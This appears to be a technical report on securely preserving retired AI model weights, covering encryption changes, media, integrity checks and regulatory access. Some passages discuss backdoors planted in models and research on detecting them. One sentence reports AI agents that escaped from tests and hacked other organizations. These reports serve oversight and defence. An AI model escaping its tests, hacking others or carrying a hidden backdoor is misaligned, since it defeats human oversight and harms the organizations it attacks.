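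For a weight archive, gathering people and moving copies takes longer than computation. An HSM can re-wrap a hundred data keys in seconds, but enough custodians must first travel to it and activate it. Someone may also have to collect offline copies from another country. If all three copies are in the same building for re-encryption, one fire could destroy the archive, so staff should fetch one copy and leave the other two at their separate sites until the new ones are ready.

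The weights are also easier to steal during re-encryption, because an intruder who controls the computer can take the old data key, the new one and the unencrypted files. The HSM should therefore release the keys for one model at a time. A 2 TB model takes 83 minutes to process at 400 megabytes per second, after which staff erase its keys from memory. If staff discover an intruder after an hour, the intruder has had access to at most one model instead of a hundred. The computer should have no network connection, and staff should wipe it when they finish.

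Forgotten backups can undo this effort, because a thief will look for the copy with the weakest encryption. If an employee made a fourth copy during a drive replacement eight years ago and left it in a cabinet, re-encrypting the three official copies leaves the fourth with its old encryption. Staff should log every drive and tape by serial number, from first write to destruction. If a drive is missing, they should treat its contents as stolen.

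These delays matter less than they would for an online system, because a thief has to enter the building where a copy is stored before he can exploit its weak cipher. If each of three sites has a 1% yearly chance of theft, the chance of a theft during a one-month delay is about 0.25%. Damaging the only good copy in a hurried change would be much worse, so a developer can reasonably spend a week testing its procedure first.

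### Checking the new copies and destroying the old ones

Re-encryption changes every encrypted file but should leave the weights unchanged. Staff decrypt each old file and compare its hash with the manifest before encrypting it again. They then read the new file back from each new drive, decrypt it and compare the hash a second time. The second check is needed because a faulty memory chip could change the data after the first check, putting the same error in all three new copies.

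Layering makes checking safer because staff never have to decrypt the weights. They can remove only the new layer and compare the result with the hash of the old encrypted file. ArchiveSafe LT likewise computes its hashes from encrypted files. An archive that plans to use layers should record both sets of hashes.

Staff should keep at least one old copy, and the keys that open it, until every new file has passed its checks at two sites and a second HSM has unwrapped every new data key. They should also postpone HSM updates until then, because an update may disable an old algorithm.

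After a routine replacement of the encryption, staff only need to destroy every copy of the old data key. If the cipher is weak or the key has leaked, they have to destroy the old encrypted files, because an attacker may be able to break the cipher or may already have the key. Overwriting a 20 TB drive at 250 megabytes per second takes 22 hours and can miss damaged areas, while an industrial shredder destroys the drive in minutes. Two people should check the serial number against the log, watch the destruction and sign the record.

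If the weakness was only in the key wrapping, staff can keep the weight files but must find and erase every old wrapped data key, including those in small files stored beside the weights on offline drives. On some kinds of tape, they cannot erase a single file without rewriting the whole tape, which is another reason to store the wrapped keys on separate media.

### Official deadlines and whom they bind

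On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026). For "high value assets" and "high impact systems", it gives federal agencies until 31 December 2030 to use post-quantum methods for establishing keys, and until 31 December 2031 for signatures. Vought's memorandum, which carries out the order, lets agencies finish their remaining systems by 2035. Otto's description of the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 therefore doesn't apply to every system.

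The order instructs officials to propose, by 19 December 2026, a rule that would require certain federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. The order does not bind private companies directly, but an AI developer that sells to the government may have to comply, depending on the rule's final wording.

National security systems, which include classified and many military networks, have separate requirements called CNSA 2.0. Otto reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* gives 2030 as the date for phasing out older equipment and 2035 for completing the change. The Department of War has set earlier dates for its own systems, which must support post-quantum methods by the end of 2030 and use them by the end of 2031, with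 some exceptions.

Vought tells agencies to align their plans with NIST's report on the transition, IR 8547. The report's 2024 draft proposed discouraging 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallowing all RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2035. NIST must also complete a trial migration of some of its own systems by the end of 2027.

Non-binding guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations to plan their move to post-quantum cryptography by 2028, make the most important changes by 2031 and finish by 2035. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* reports that on 2 December 2026 the agency called for urgent action but kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work.

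| Date | What should happen | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases use quantum-resistant algorithms | Buyers for US national security systems, and indirectly their suppliers |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI move their own systems | Nobody else; the companies chose the target |
| End of 2030 | Important systems establish keys with post-quantum methods | US federal agencies, except for national security systems |
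| 1 January 2031 | UK organizations finish their highest-priority changes | Nobody; official advice |
| End of 2031 | Important systems use post-quantum signatures | US federal agencies, except for national security systems |
| 2035 | Remaining systems follow | US federal agencies; also the date in UK advice |

The target announced by Anthropic and OpenAI is the most relevant to weight archives. The companies had planned to take several more years, and they now intend to finish critical systems first. They did not mention retired weights in their statement. An archive that still wraps data keys with RSA or elliptic curves should count as critical, because a thief could copy those keys at any time before staff replace them. Even a mid-2027 deadline allows more time than re-wrapping needs.

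### A review schedule

NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. A review every five years would once have been enough for an archive, but several important findings appeared in the second half of 2026 alone. A developer could divide the work as follows.

| How often | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| Every month | One named person reads announcements from NIST, the NSA and the NCSC, and compares new attacks with the archive's thresholds |
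| Every year | Compare the inventory with the actual equipment; find every drive in the log; re-wrap one model's data key as a test; ask an outside cryptographer to review the algorithms |
| Whenever drives or HSMs need replacing | Decide whether to change the encryption at the same time |
| Every five years | Re-encrypt one model from start to finish and record how long each step takes |

Changing the encryption while replacing drives avoids a separate round of copying, since staff have to read and rewrite all the files anyway. Vought similarly tells agencies to include post-quantum upgrades in their planned hardware replacements.

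The monthly reader needs a deputy and a direct way to contact someone who can start the emergency plan. Otherwise the archive's staff could miss a serious warning because one employee is on leave.

### An emergency plan

An emergency plan should let staff begin without waiting for a budget or a new contract. The developer should keep enough blank drives or tapes for one complete copy, tested software for a second cipher, and a signed document that says who may start the plan. The following timetable is for responding to a practical attack on the cipher that protects 200 TB of weights at three sites.

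| Days | Action |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Confirm the attack with two outside cryptographers; stop all deposits and transport; disconnect any online copy |
| 3–7 | Call the custodians to the HSM; bring one copy to the disconnected computer; order media for the other two copies; test the new cipher on one file |
| 8–19 | Add a layer to every model, starting with the most dangerous ones, and check the results |
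| 20–25 | Deliver the new copies to the sites and check a sample there |
| 26–30 | Destroy the old copies and close the log entries |

If the new media arrive late, staff should make one new copy first and leave the other old copies under guard. The ten most dangerous models in the sample threat model take up 20 TB, which one drive can read in 14 hours, so staff could re-encrypt them long before the rest.

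A leaked data key requires the same steps, but only for the model it decrypts, and staff don't need to consult cryptographers. If the wrapping algorithm fails and nobody could have copied the wrapped keys, the custodians can re-wrap all the keys on the day they arrive. Most of the remaining work is then searching the three sites for old wrapped keys.

The person in charge should also have the authority to stop the replacement. If the report of an attack proves wrong on day 5, staff can return the copy to its site and record what they learned. The archive will still have all its old copies and keys.

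## Keeping the copies readable and proving they are unchanged

An archived file can change because its tape or disk decays, or because someone alters it on purpose. Regular checks and spare copies are enough to detect and repair most decay, but detecting deliberate changes also requires signed manifests and records that outsiders hold.

### How often to check

Many storage faults are silent. A few bits change, and nobody knows until someone reads the file. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, cites an estimate that silent faults on disks are five times as common as complete failures. The paper also calculates the risk of losing data kept for 50 years as two copies on separate disks. The risk is 79% if nobody looks for silent faults, but 0.8% if staff read both disks three times a year and repair any damage from the good copy.

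The second figure comes from a formula for the average time until both copies are bad at once:

T ≈ αM² / (D + R)

M is the average time before a copy develops a silent fault, D is the average time before someone finds it, and R is the time it takes to repair. The factor α is 1 if faults in the two copies are independent, and smaller if one fault makes another more likely. Baker and colleagues set M at 280,000 hours, or 32 years. Checks every four months find a fault after two months on average, so D is 1,460 hours, and R is 20 minutes. If faults are independent, T, the average time before the data is lost, is about 6,100 years. If one fault makes the next ten times as likely, α is 0.1 and the 50-year risk of loss rises to 7.8%.

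Suppose an archive holds c copies of a model, each with an independent 2% chance per year of going bad unnoticed, and staff check every copy every t years and replace the bad ones. The chance that a given copy goes bad between two checks is p = 1 − 0.98ᵗ, and the chance of losing the model within 30 years is 1 − (1 − pᶜ)^(30/t).

| Time between checks | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
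| 6 months | 0.6% | 0.006% | under 0.00001% |
| 1 year | 1.2% | 0.02% | 0.00001% |
| 5 years | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 10 years | 9.7% | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| No checks | 21% | 9.4% | 1.9% |

The sample threat model for 50 models allowed a 0.1% risk of losing each one. With three copies, yearly checks keep the risk within that limit, but checking only every five years makes it five times the limit.

*Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies* (Altman and Landau, 2024) found the same pattern in simulations of document collections. Three copies with yearly checks survived better than five without, and five with yearly checks lasted a century with little or no loss. The paper also simulated wars and recessions that disabled several storage companies at once. Protecting against the worst of these took seven or eight copies and weekly tests, though each test only had to retrieve a few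 documents to confirm that a company still had the collection. The equivalent for offline copies is a short monthly report from each site confirming that the drives are there and their seals are intact.

The yearly check has to cover every file. If staff instead check a random 10% of the files each month, they will miss about 28% of the files over a year.

### Where to put the copies

Extra copies help little if one event can destroy them all. Baker and colleagues describe a New York data center destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup across the river took over correctly, but staff could not reach it through the chaos, and it eventually stopped working. The sample threat model's three sites in two countries avoid this problem. The sites should also have different administrators and use drives from different makers.

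Checking a copy can damage it. Baker and colleagues prefer online disks to offline tapes partly because people drop and misplace tapes, and reading wears them out. Staff at an offline archive can limit this danger by checking each copy at its own site, one site every four months. If a faulty drive or a careless procedure damages the first copy, they will find out before they check the second.

### Choosing and replacing the media

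| Medium | Approximate life | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic tape | 10–50 years | Newer drives may not read it |
| Hard disk | 3–5 years | Needs frequent replacement |
| Flash drive | A few years without power | Loses its electrical charge |
| CD-ROM | Often 2–5 years | Fails long before its advertised life |
| Glass | Over 10,000 years in aging tests | Not yet on sale |

The tape and hard disk lifetimes come from ITPro's *Why long-term data storage continues to challenge businesses*, and the CD-ROM lifetime comes from studies that Baker and colleagues cite.

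Tape is currently the best medium for an archive. The newest cartridges in LTO, the dominant tape format, hold up to 40 TB (LTO Program, *LTO-10 Technology*), so 100 TB of weights fits on three. Staff can buy write-once cartridges, which a drive will not overwrite, but a thief could still replace a cartridge with a different one.

A tape may outlast the drives that can read it. Blocks and Files' *Latest generation LTO-10 tape arrives at Spectra Logic* explains that LTO drives up to the seventh generation could read tapes two generations older, while eighth- and ninth-generation drives could read tapes only one generation older. LTO-10 drives cannot read any older tapes, and the LTO Program will not decide whether LTO-11 drives can read LTO-10 tapes until it writes the LTO-11 specification.

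An archive should therefore keep two working drives of every generation it uses, at different sites. Staff should move the files to new media when the first of these things happens:

- The manufacturer announces that it will stop making the drives.
- The tapes are ten years old.
- The yearly check finds more read errors than the year before.
- Only one working drive remains.

At ten-year intervals, a 30-year archive needs two moves after the original recording. Each move needs the same checks as a re-encryption.

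Glass could make most of these moves unnecessary. Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to write data inside a glass plate, and a microscope reads it back. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* reports 4.8 TB in a plate 12 cm square and 2 mm thick. One laser beam writes 25.6 megabits per second, so writing a 2 TB model would take about a week. Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, says that the research ended in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. Glass plates cannot be rewritten, so if the cipher protecting encrypted data weakened, staff would have to make new plates and destroy the old ones.

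### Erasure coding

Erasure coding protects against loss with less storage than full copies. Tabassum (2024), in *Integrity Protections for Secure Long-term Storage*, explains that erasure coding splits data into m blocks and calculates extra ones to make n in total, so that any m of them can rebuild the data. Unlike a secret share, an erasure-coded block can reveal part of the data, so staff should encrypt the weights before encoding them.

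Three full copies of a 100 TB archive, each at a separate site, fill nine 40 TB tapes and survive the loss of any two sites. An erasure code that can rebuild the archive from any three of five blocks also survives the loss of two sites, and it fills only five tapes. But saving four tapes does not justify maintaining five sites and needing blocks from three of them to restore a model.

Erasure coding is more useful within a site. If staff add a fourth tape to each set of three, any three of the four can rebuild the full set. The site can then replace one bad tape without waiting for a courier from another country.

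### What one flipped bit can do

The effect of a flipped bit on an encrypted file depends on the cipher's mode, the way it handles data longer than one 16-byte block. In counter mode, one wrong bit in the encrypted file causes one wrong bit in the weights. In XTS, a mode for encrypting disks, one wrong bit scrambles a 16-byte block, which holds eight two-byte weights. GCM adds a tag that reveals any change, and software normally won't decrypt a file whose tag doesn't match, so one bad bit can make a 5 GB file unusable.

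GCM is still the best of these modes for an archive, because it never produces wrong weights without warning. If staff encrypt each file in 1 MB chunks with separate tags, a flipped bit makes them lose one chunk rather than the whole file, and they can copy that chunk from another site.

A flipped bit in the wrapped data key is more serious, because without the key the whole model is unreadable. Staff could try flipping each of the wrapped key's few hundred bits in turn until it unwraps, but this fails if more than one bit has flipped. Altman and Landau recommend keeping at least four copies of the keys and checking them every month. For a key that needs three shares, their rule requires six, and the 3-of-7 scheme provides seven.

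A flipped bit in the weights may do almost nothing or ruin the model. The common two-byte format bfloat16 uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent, which sets its size, and seven for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.504. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm the other values in the model's calculations.

*Not All Errors Are Equal (2026)* supports this with experiments that flipped bits in calculations using another two-byte format, float16. Flipping the top exponent bit reduced a Phi model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 63%, while flipping other bits left it between 80% and 93%. The paper found bfloat16 more vulnerable because its exponent is longer. These faults occurred during computation, so the figures apply only indirectly to stored weights.

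In *Rotated Robustness (2026)*, researchers randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of a small model's weights and repeated the experiment 500 times. Most of the damaged models worked almost normally, but 26 failed badly, and in some of those a single bit was enough. Flipping deliberately chosen bits is more dangerous. *SBFA (2025)* lists 15 bits in the model Qwen3-4B and 40 in the larger Qwen3-14B, any one of which, if flipped, could ruin the model's score on a general-knowledge test.

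Test scores are a poor way to find flipped bits in archived weights. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs (2026)* concludes that a drop in accuracy doesn't fully describe the effects of a flipped bit. A hash comparison detects any flip, including those that barely affect the score.

### Why an altered model can pass ordinary tests

In 2011 the US National Archives discovered that a researcher had changed the date on a pardon signed by Abraham Lincoln from 1864 to 1865 to support a claim in his book. Tabassum points out that archivists confirmed the change by examining the paper and ink, and that a digital file offers no such evidence. AI companies face tampering by insiders too, and Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, mention an intern who sabotaged ByteDance's internal models.

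Someone who alters a model can add a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Testers are unlikely to find it unless they happen to use the trigger.

Researchers have begun to look for backdoors in the weights instead. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights (2026)* presents a method that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. In eight models designed to evade the method, the weights still contained traces of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked it first overall. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs (2026)* covers 18 models with up to 31 billion parameters. It describes its detection tools as useful for deciding which models to investigate, but not for certifying that a model is clean.

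An archive has an easier task than these researchers because it can compare the file with a record of the original, though it can trust that comparison only as much as it trusts the record.

Encryption protects against some tampering. If the weights are encrypted in counter mode without an authentication tag, someone who already has a copy of them can change the encrypted file so that it decrypts to a different model, even without the key. GCM adds a tag that reveals such changes, but an insider with the data key can still encrypt an altered model and give it a valid tag.

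### Combining the hashes in a Merkle tree

The record starts with a hash of each file. Two employees should calculate the hashes separately, with different programs, before anyone encrypts the weights. The hashes should also cover the code, tokenizer, settings and templates (the fixed text that software puts around a user's message). *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications (2026)* describes an attack that changes a model's behavior through templates outside the signed set of files. Signing every file prevents the attack, but few publishers do so.

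A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. For example, suppose four files have the hashes 17, 42, 8 and 63, and the hash of a pair (x, y) is the remainder when 3x + 5y + 7 is divided by 101. This function is far too simple for real use, but the steps are the same with SHA-256.

1. The first pair gives 3 × 17 + 5 × 42 + 7 = 268, which leaves 66.
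2. The second pair gives 3 × 8 + 5 × 63 + 7 = 346, which leaves 43.
3. Combining 66 and 43 gives 3 × 66 + 5 × 43 + 7 = 420, which leaves the root, 16.

If someone alters the third file and its hash becomes 9, the second pair gives 46 and the root becomes 31.

The tree also lets staff check one file without the others. To check the third file, they calculate its hash, 8. They then need only the fourth file's hash, 63, and the first pair's result, 66, to calculate the root and compare it with the recorded 16. For a model with 400 files, they need nine other hashes, or 288 bytes.

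Staff can build the tree from 1 MB blocks instead of whole files. A 2 TB model has two million blocks, whose hashes take up 64 MB. Staff can then use the tree to find exactly which blocks are damaged. Even if all three copies are damaged, staff can assemble a good one as long as each block is intact in at least one of them.

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about four and a half hours, which is fast enough for a yearly check. They made hashing up to 269 times as fast by using a graphics processor, which can work on many branches of a Merkle tree at once.

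### Signing the manifest

Next, the archivist puts the file hashes and the root in the manifest and signs it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this. OMS lists every file with its hash and covers the whole list with one signature. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the weights.

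Adoption of model signing is still uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. Free signing software is available. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of adoption: at the first, publishers sign their files; at the second, they also link each model to those it came from; and at the third, they add statements that software can check against an organization's rules. An archive needs the first level, and would benefit from the second if it holds several versions of one model.

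Signatures are especially useful when files are copied between sites. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that a secure download site cannot protect files once someone copies them elsewhere, for example onto a disconnected network. With a signed manifest, staff at a storage site can check a drive delivered by courier without trusting the courier.

OMS allows several kinds of keys. One option, "keyless" signing through Sigstore, ties a signature to an online identity such as an email account. This is convenient for software that will be replaced within months, but the identity provider may be gone in 30 years. An archive should use its own signing key and store the public half with every custodian. It should also avoid elliptic-curve signatures, which many signing tools use. ML-DSA is a better choice, ideally with a second signature using SPHINCS+, a NIST-approved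 method that depends only on hash functions.

### Giving outsiders a record

Someone who controls the signing key could alter a model, write a new manifest and sign it with an old date. The archivist therefore needs to put the root hash somewhere the developer cannot change it.

One such place is an append-only log, in which each new entry includes a hash of everything before it. Changing an old entry changes all the later hashes, and anyone who saved one of them will notice. Sigstore runs a public log of this kind. In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Josefsson (2026) doesn't consider Sigstore's dependence on a central log a major problem, because independent monitors and witnesses watch the log.

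An archive that adds a few models a year can use a simpler method. It can combine the root hashes of all its models into one 32-byte hash and send a signed, dated copy to a university, a law firm and a national library. Each can print the hash on a single line. A forger would have to change the records of three independent institutions.

An attacker could also target the check itself. Altman and Landau note that an archive needs seven independent sites to withstand two that cheat if the sites vote on which copy is correct. An archive with a signed manifest and outside witnesses needs fewer sites, because one honest checker can prove that a copy is wrong. Someone from another site should run each check, so that no one inspects only their own work.

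### Renewing timestamps before they can be forged

Digital signatures become less secure over time for the same reasons as encryption. Once someone can forge signatures made with a particular method, an old signature made with it no longer proves that a file is unchanged, because a forger could have made the signature recently. Hash functions also become less secure. The US government adopted SHA-1 in 1995, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

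The standard remedy builds on work that Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published in 1991. A timestamping service signs a document's hash together with the date, which proves the document existed by then. Smith and colleagues explain how a chain of these timestamps can outlast each signature method in it. Before the first method fails, a service adds a second timestamp that covers both the document and the first timestamp.

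Suppose an archivist timestamps a model's manifest with method A in 2027 and again with method B in 2037, and someone learns to forge A timestamps in 2041. A forger can then produce a false manifest with an A timestamp dated 2027, but not the B timestamp from 2037 that should cover it. If the archivist had waited until 2042 to use B, the second timestamp would prove only that the first existed in 2042, when it could already have been a forgery.

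The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard published in 2007 as RFC 4998, defines a file format for such chains and two kinds of renewal. If only the signature method is weakening, the service signs the previous timestamp again, which takes seconds. If the hash function is weakening, staff must rehash all the original files with a new function and get a timestamp covering the new hashes and the old chain. For a 100 TB archive, they can do this during a yearly check.

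Tabassum notes that renewal cannot prevent tampering if a method fails suddenly while still in use. An archive can prepare for this by getting timestamps from two services that use different methods. The printed hashes at the outside institutions also help, because a broken signature method does not change what is on paper. A developer whose current timestamps rely on elliptic curves should add a post-quantum timestamp now, given the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

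### When a published hash weakens secrecy

Publishing a hash gives away a little information. Anyone with a supposed copy of the weights can use the hash to check whether the copy is genuine, which would help a thief sell stolen weights. An attacker with unlimited computing power could also try every possible file and keep those that match.

The second danger matters for secret sharing, which is supposed to protect a secret even against unlimited computing power. According to Smith and colleagues, the paper on LINCOS, a long-term storage system, pointed out that hashes in a timestamp chain undermine this guarantee. A 32-byte hash matches an enormous number of possible large weight files but only about one possible 32-byte key share, so the signed list of share hashes from the key ceremony should stay private. No realistic computer could search 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, but publishing the list would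 make the guarantee depend on the hash function instead of being unconditional.

LINCOS replaces the hashes with commitments. A commitment resembles a sealed envelope, because it hides its contents and the owner cannot change them later. In the Pedersen commitment that LINCOS uses, the owner of a number m picks a random number r and publishes

C = gᵐhʳ (mod p)

where g, h and p are public. With g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23, the numbers m = 4 and r = 7 give C = 9. But m = 5 and r = 0 also give 9, and every other possible m has a matching r. Even unlimited computing power therefore cannot reveal which m the owner chose. To open the commitment, the owner publishes m and r.

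The weakness is in the protection against changes. Someone who discovers that 3 = 2⁸ (mod 23) can calculate a matching r for any m, and so change the contents after committing to them. With large numbers, finding the exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. Tabassum explains that no commitment can both hide its contents and prevent changes against unlimited computing power. The Pedersen commitment makes the right compromise for an archive, because staff can renew the protection against changes with a new timestamp but cannot make a leaked secret private again.

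Most archives can use a simpler method, which is to hash the root together with a random 32-byte number and publish only the result. A thief cannot then use the published hash to prove that stolen weights are genuine.

### What matching hashes cannot prove

A matching hash proves that a file is the one the archivist recorded, but not that the model was sound at the time. If an employee added a backdoor during training, the archive will preserve it. The developer can partly address this by recording hashes when training ends, when the model is released and when it is retired. If all three match, nobody altered the weights in between.

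The archived file may also differ from the one that customers used. Developers often quantize a model before running it, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the quantized file from the original weights with certainty. After supplying a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision of each part, they reproduced seven of eight test files bit for bit.

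An archive should keep both the version that customers used and the full-precision weights, and sign both. It should also record how the developer converted one into the other, including the software version, compiler settings and calibration data. Future researchers can then repeat the conversion and confirm that one file was made from the other. Liu and Tsai caution that repeating the conversion would not reveal a malicious change in the full-precision weights, because a correct conversion would carry the change into the customer version.

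## Giving auditors, researchers and investigators access

Matching hashes show that an archived model is unchanged, but anyone who wants to know what the model can do has to run it. Running it for an outsider means loading decrypted weights onto a working computer. The archive should therefore give each outsider the least access needed to answer their question.

### Matching access to the visitor's purpose

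Some visitors only want to question the model. Others want to read its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) or fine-tune it (train it further on new data), and a few ask for a copy of its weights.

| What the visitor wants to do | Least access that serves the purpose | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Query interface: the visitor sends text and receives text | Answers that a competitor could use to imitate the model |
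| Measure activations by a planned method | Remote environment: the visitor submits a program, staff run it beside the weights, and only the results come out | Data hidden in the results |
| Fine-tune the model | The same remote environment; staff delete the changed weights afterwards | Dangerous answers from a model that has lost its safety training |
| Explore the model or its files without a fixed plan | Supervised secure room on the developer's premises | Anything the visitor can memorize, photograph or carry out |
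| Hold a copy | Transfer of the files | Everything, permanently |

Activations are much larger than answers. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). That is 2 MB per token, or 2 GB for a 1,000-token text. Researchers rarely need to export all of this. If they are looking for a pattern that shows when the model is lying, they can build a detector in the remote environment and export only that. A detector for one layer may consist of 10,000 numbers, or 20 KB.

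*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet standard, warns that developers need to protect internal representations and repeated detailed outputs as well as weight files. Even small outputs can be valuable, so the archive should limit how many queries a visitor can make and return only text unless the visitor needs more.

Almost no auditors, researchers or investigators need a copy of the weights. To confirm that the developer has kept its promise to preserve the weights, they can watch staff decrypt the files and compare the hashes with those recorded when the model was retired. Transferring a copy makes sense when the recipient is a successor archive, or when the model is old enough that it offers a thief nothing better than free models do.

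### What outside testers get today

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, treats a query interface with generous limits as the minimum level of access. It says greater assurance will probably require access to weights, activations and logits (the scores a model gives each possible next token), or permission to fine-tune the model. Auditors should also see internal documents such as incident reports, risk assessments and decision logs. For a retired model, these records should be archived too, because the employees who could explain them will leave.

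The best-known outside tests have given testers little more than the minimum access. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models through their programming interfaces, with some safeguards relaxed. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested GPT-5 before its release that August and could read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Anthropic has given the US and UK government testing institutes versions of its models without safeguards, along with scores from its safety filters. None of these testers is known to have received the weights.

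All of them also tested models that were already running. Before anyone can test an archived model, staff have to bring custodians together to unlock the keys, then find hardware and rebuild the software, so even a simple question can take weeks to answer.

### The objection that tight access blocks scrutiny

Many researchers think such limits prevent serious scrutiny. Stephen Casper and others argued in 2024 that auditors who can only query a model will miss faults, such as backdoors, that they could find by examining its internals. The developer also decides who gets access, so it can refuse its critics or keep them waiting. Restricted access is a bigger problem for an archived model, which has no ordinary users who might notice a fault by accident.

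The argument against handing over the weights is that nobody can undo a leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that deeper access could expose valuable or security-critical material to leaks, theft or sabotage, and it calls for access that is "secure enough to reassure auditees". Most methods for examining a model's internals also don't require the researcher to possess the files. For example, a program that reads activations works equally well in a university laboratory or in the developer's remote environment.

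That answers the complaint about depth, but the developer still decides who gets access. It could hand that decision to a small outside panel that hears appeals against refusals and must rule within, say, 30 days. The developer should also publish the number of requests it receives and refuses each year. Its agreement with researchers should let it remove keys, weights and specific security details from a paper, but not embarrassing findings.

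### What the European Commission can demand

Some outside evaluators don't need the developer's consent. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider obeys the law or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

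The regulation allows the Commission to request access to weights, source code and the computers that host a model, and this access can exceed what the provider's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, which gives a developer grounds to offer access in a secure room instead of a copy. The Commission may also set a minimum speed for the model and a deadline. An archive that needs three months to restart a model could miss that deadline, although the developer can ask for more time.

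The Commission may require a provider to disable logs that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This conflicts with good archive practice. A developer can prepare by keeping one log of what the evaluators type and another of the number of outgoing bytes and who enters the room. It could then offer to switch off the first and ask to keep the second. If the Commission refuses, the developer could propose that the evaluators keep the second log themselves.

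The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It has to consider, among other things, whether the experts have adequate security and any contracts they had with the provider or its competitors during the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing but cannot veto an appointment.

Neither text mentions retired models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the legal definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion does not obviously cover a model that customers once used, but it might cover one that the developer only used internally. Anthropic has promised to preserve some of those internal models as well.

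PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025. A developer could argue that an older model withdrawn before August 2027 never came under the Commission's powers. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine for misconduct that occurred while a model was on sale. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to ten years in total plus any time spent in court. Refusing a valid request for access would probably count as new misconduct, even for an old model.

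The Commission's powers under the AI Act seem to cover a retired model that was on the EU market while the rules applied to it, but no one is known to have tested this. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information about AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents at all. The outcome may show how broadly the Commission can interpret the Act's research exclusion.

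### What the FTC and the courts can demand

In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) lists documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, but not model weights. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

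The statute behind these demands, which govinfo publishes, covers "documentary material or tangible things" relevant to a possible violation. It doesn't mention AI models or weights. A drive full of weights is clearly a tangible thing, but a company could argue that the files on it are neither tangible things nor documentary material. The statute makes no exception for discontinued products, so a retired model could be relevant to a claim that its maker had misled customers about it.

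The FTC could still demand the archive if the company moved it elsewhere, because it can demand anything in a company's "possession, custody, or control" and can also send a demand directly to an outside custodian. The recipient has 20 days, or until the deadline in the demand if that comes sooner, to ask the FTC to change or withdraw it. That request pauses the deadline for the disputed parts, but the recipient still has to comply with the rest. If it refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

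Private lawsuits may be a more likely route to retired weights. US court rules let the parties request relevant electronic data from each other, including weights, and a judge can limit the inspection to named experts in a secure room. OpenAI used a similar arrangement when *The New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement. The newspaper's lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI controlled, and in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the lawyers' work. Whoever runs a secure room therefore needs to back up visitors' work as well as protect the weights.

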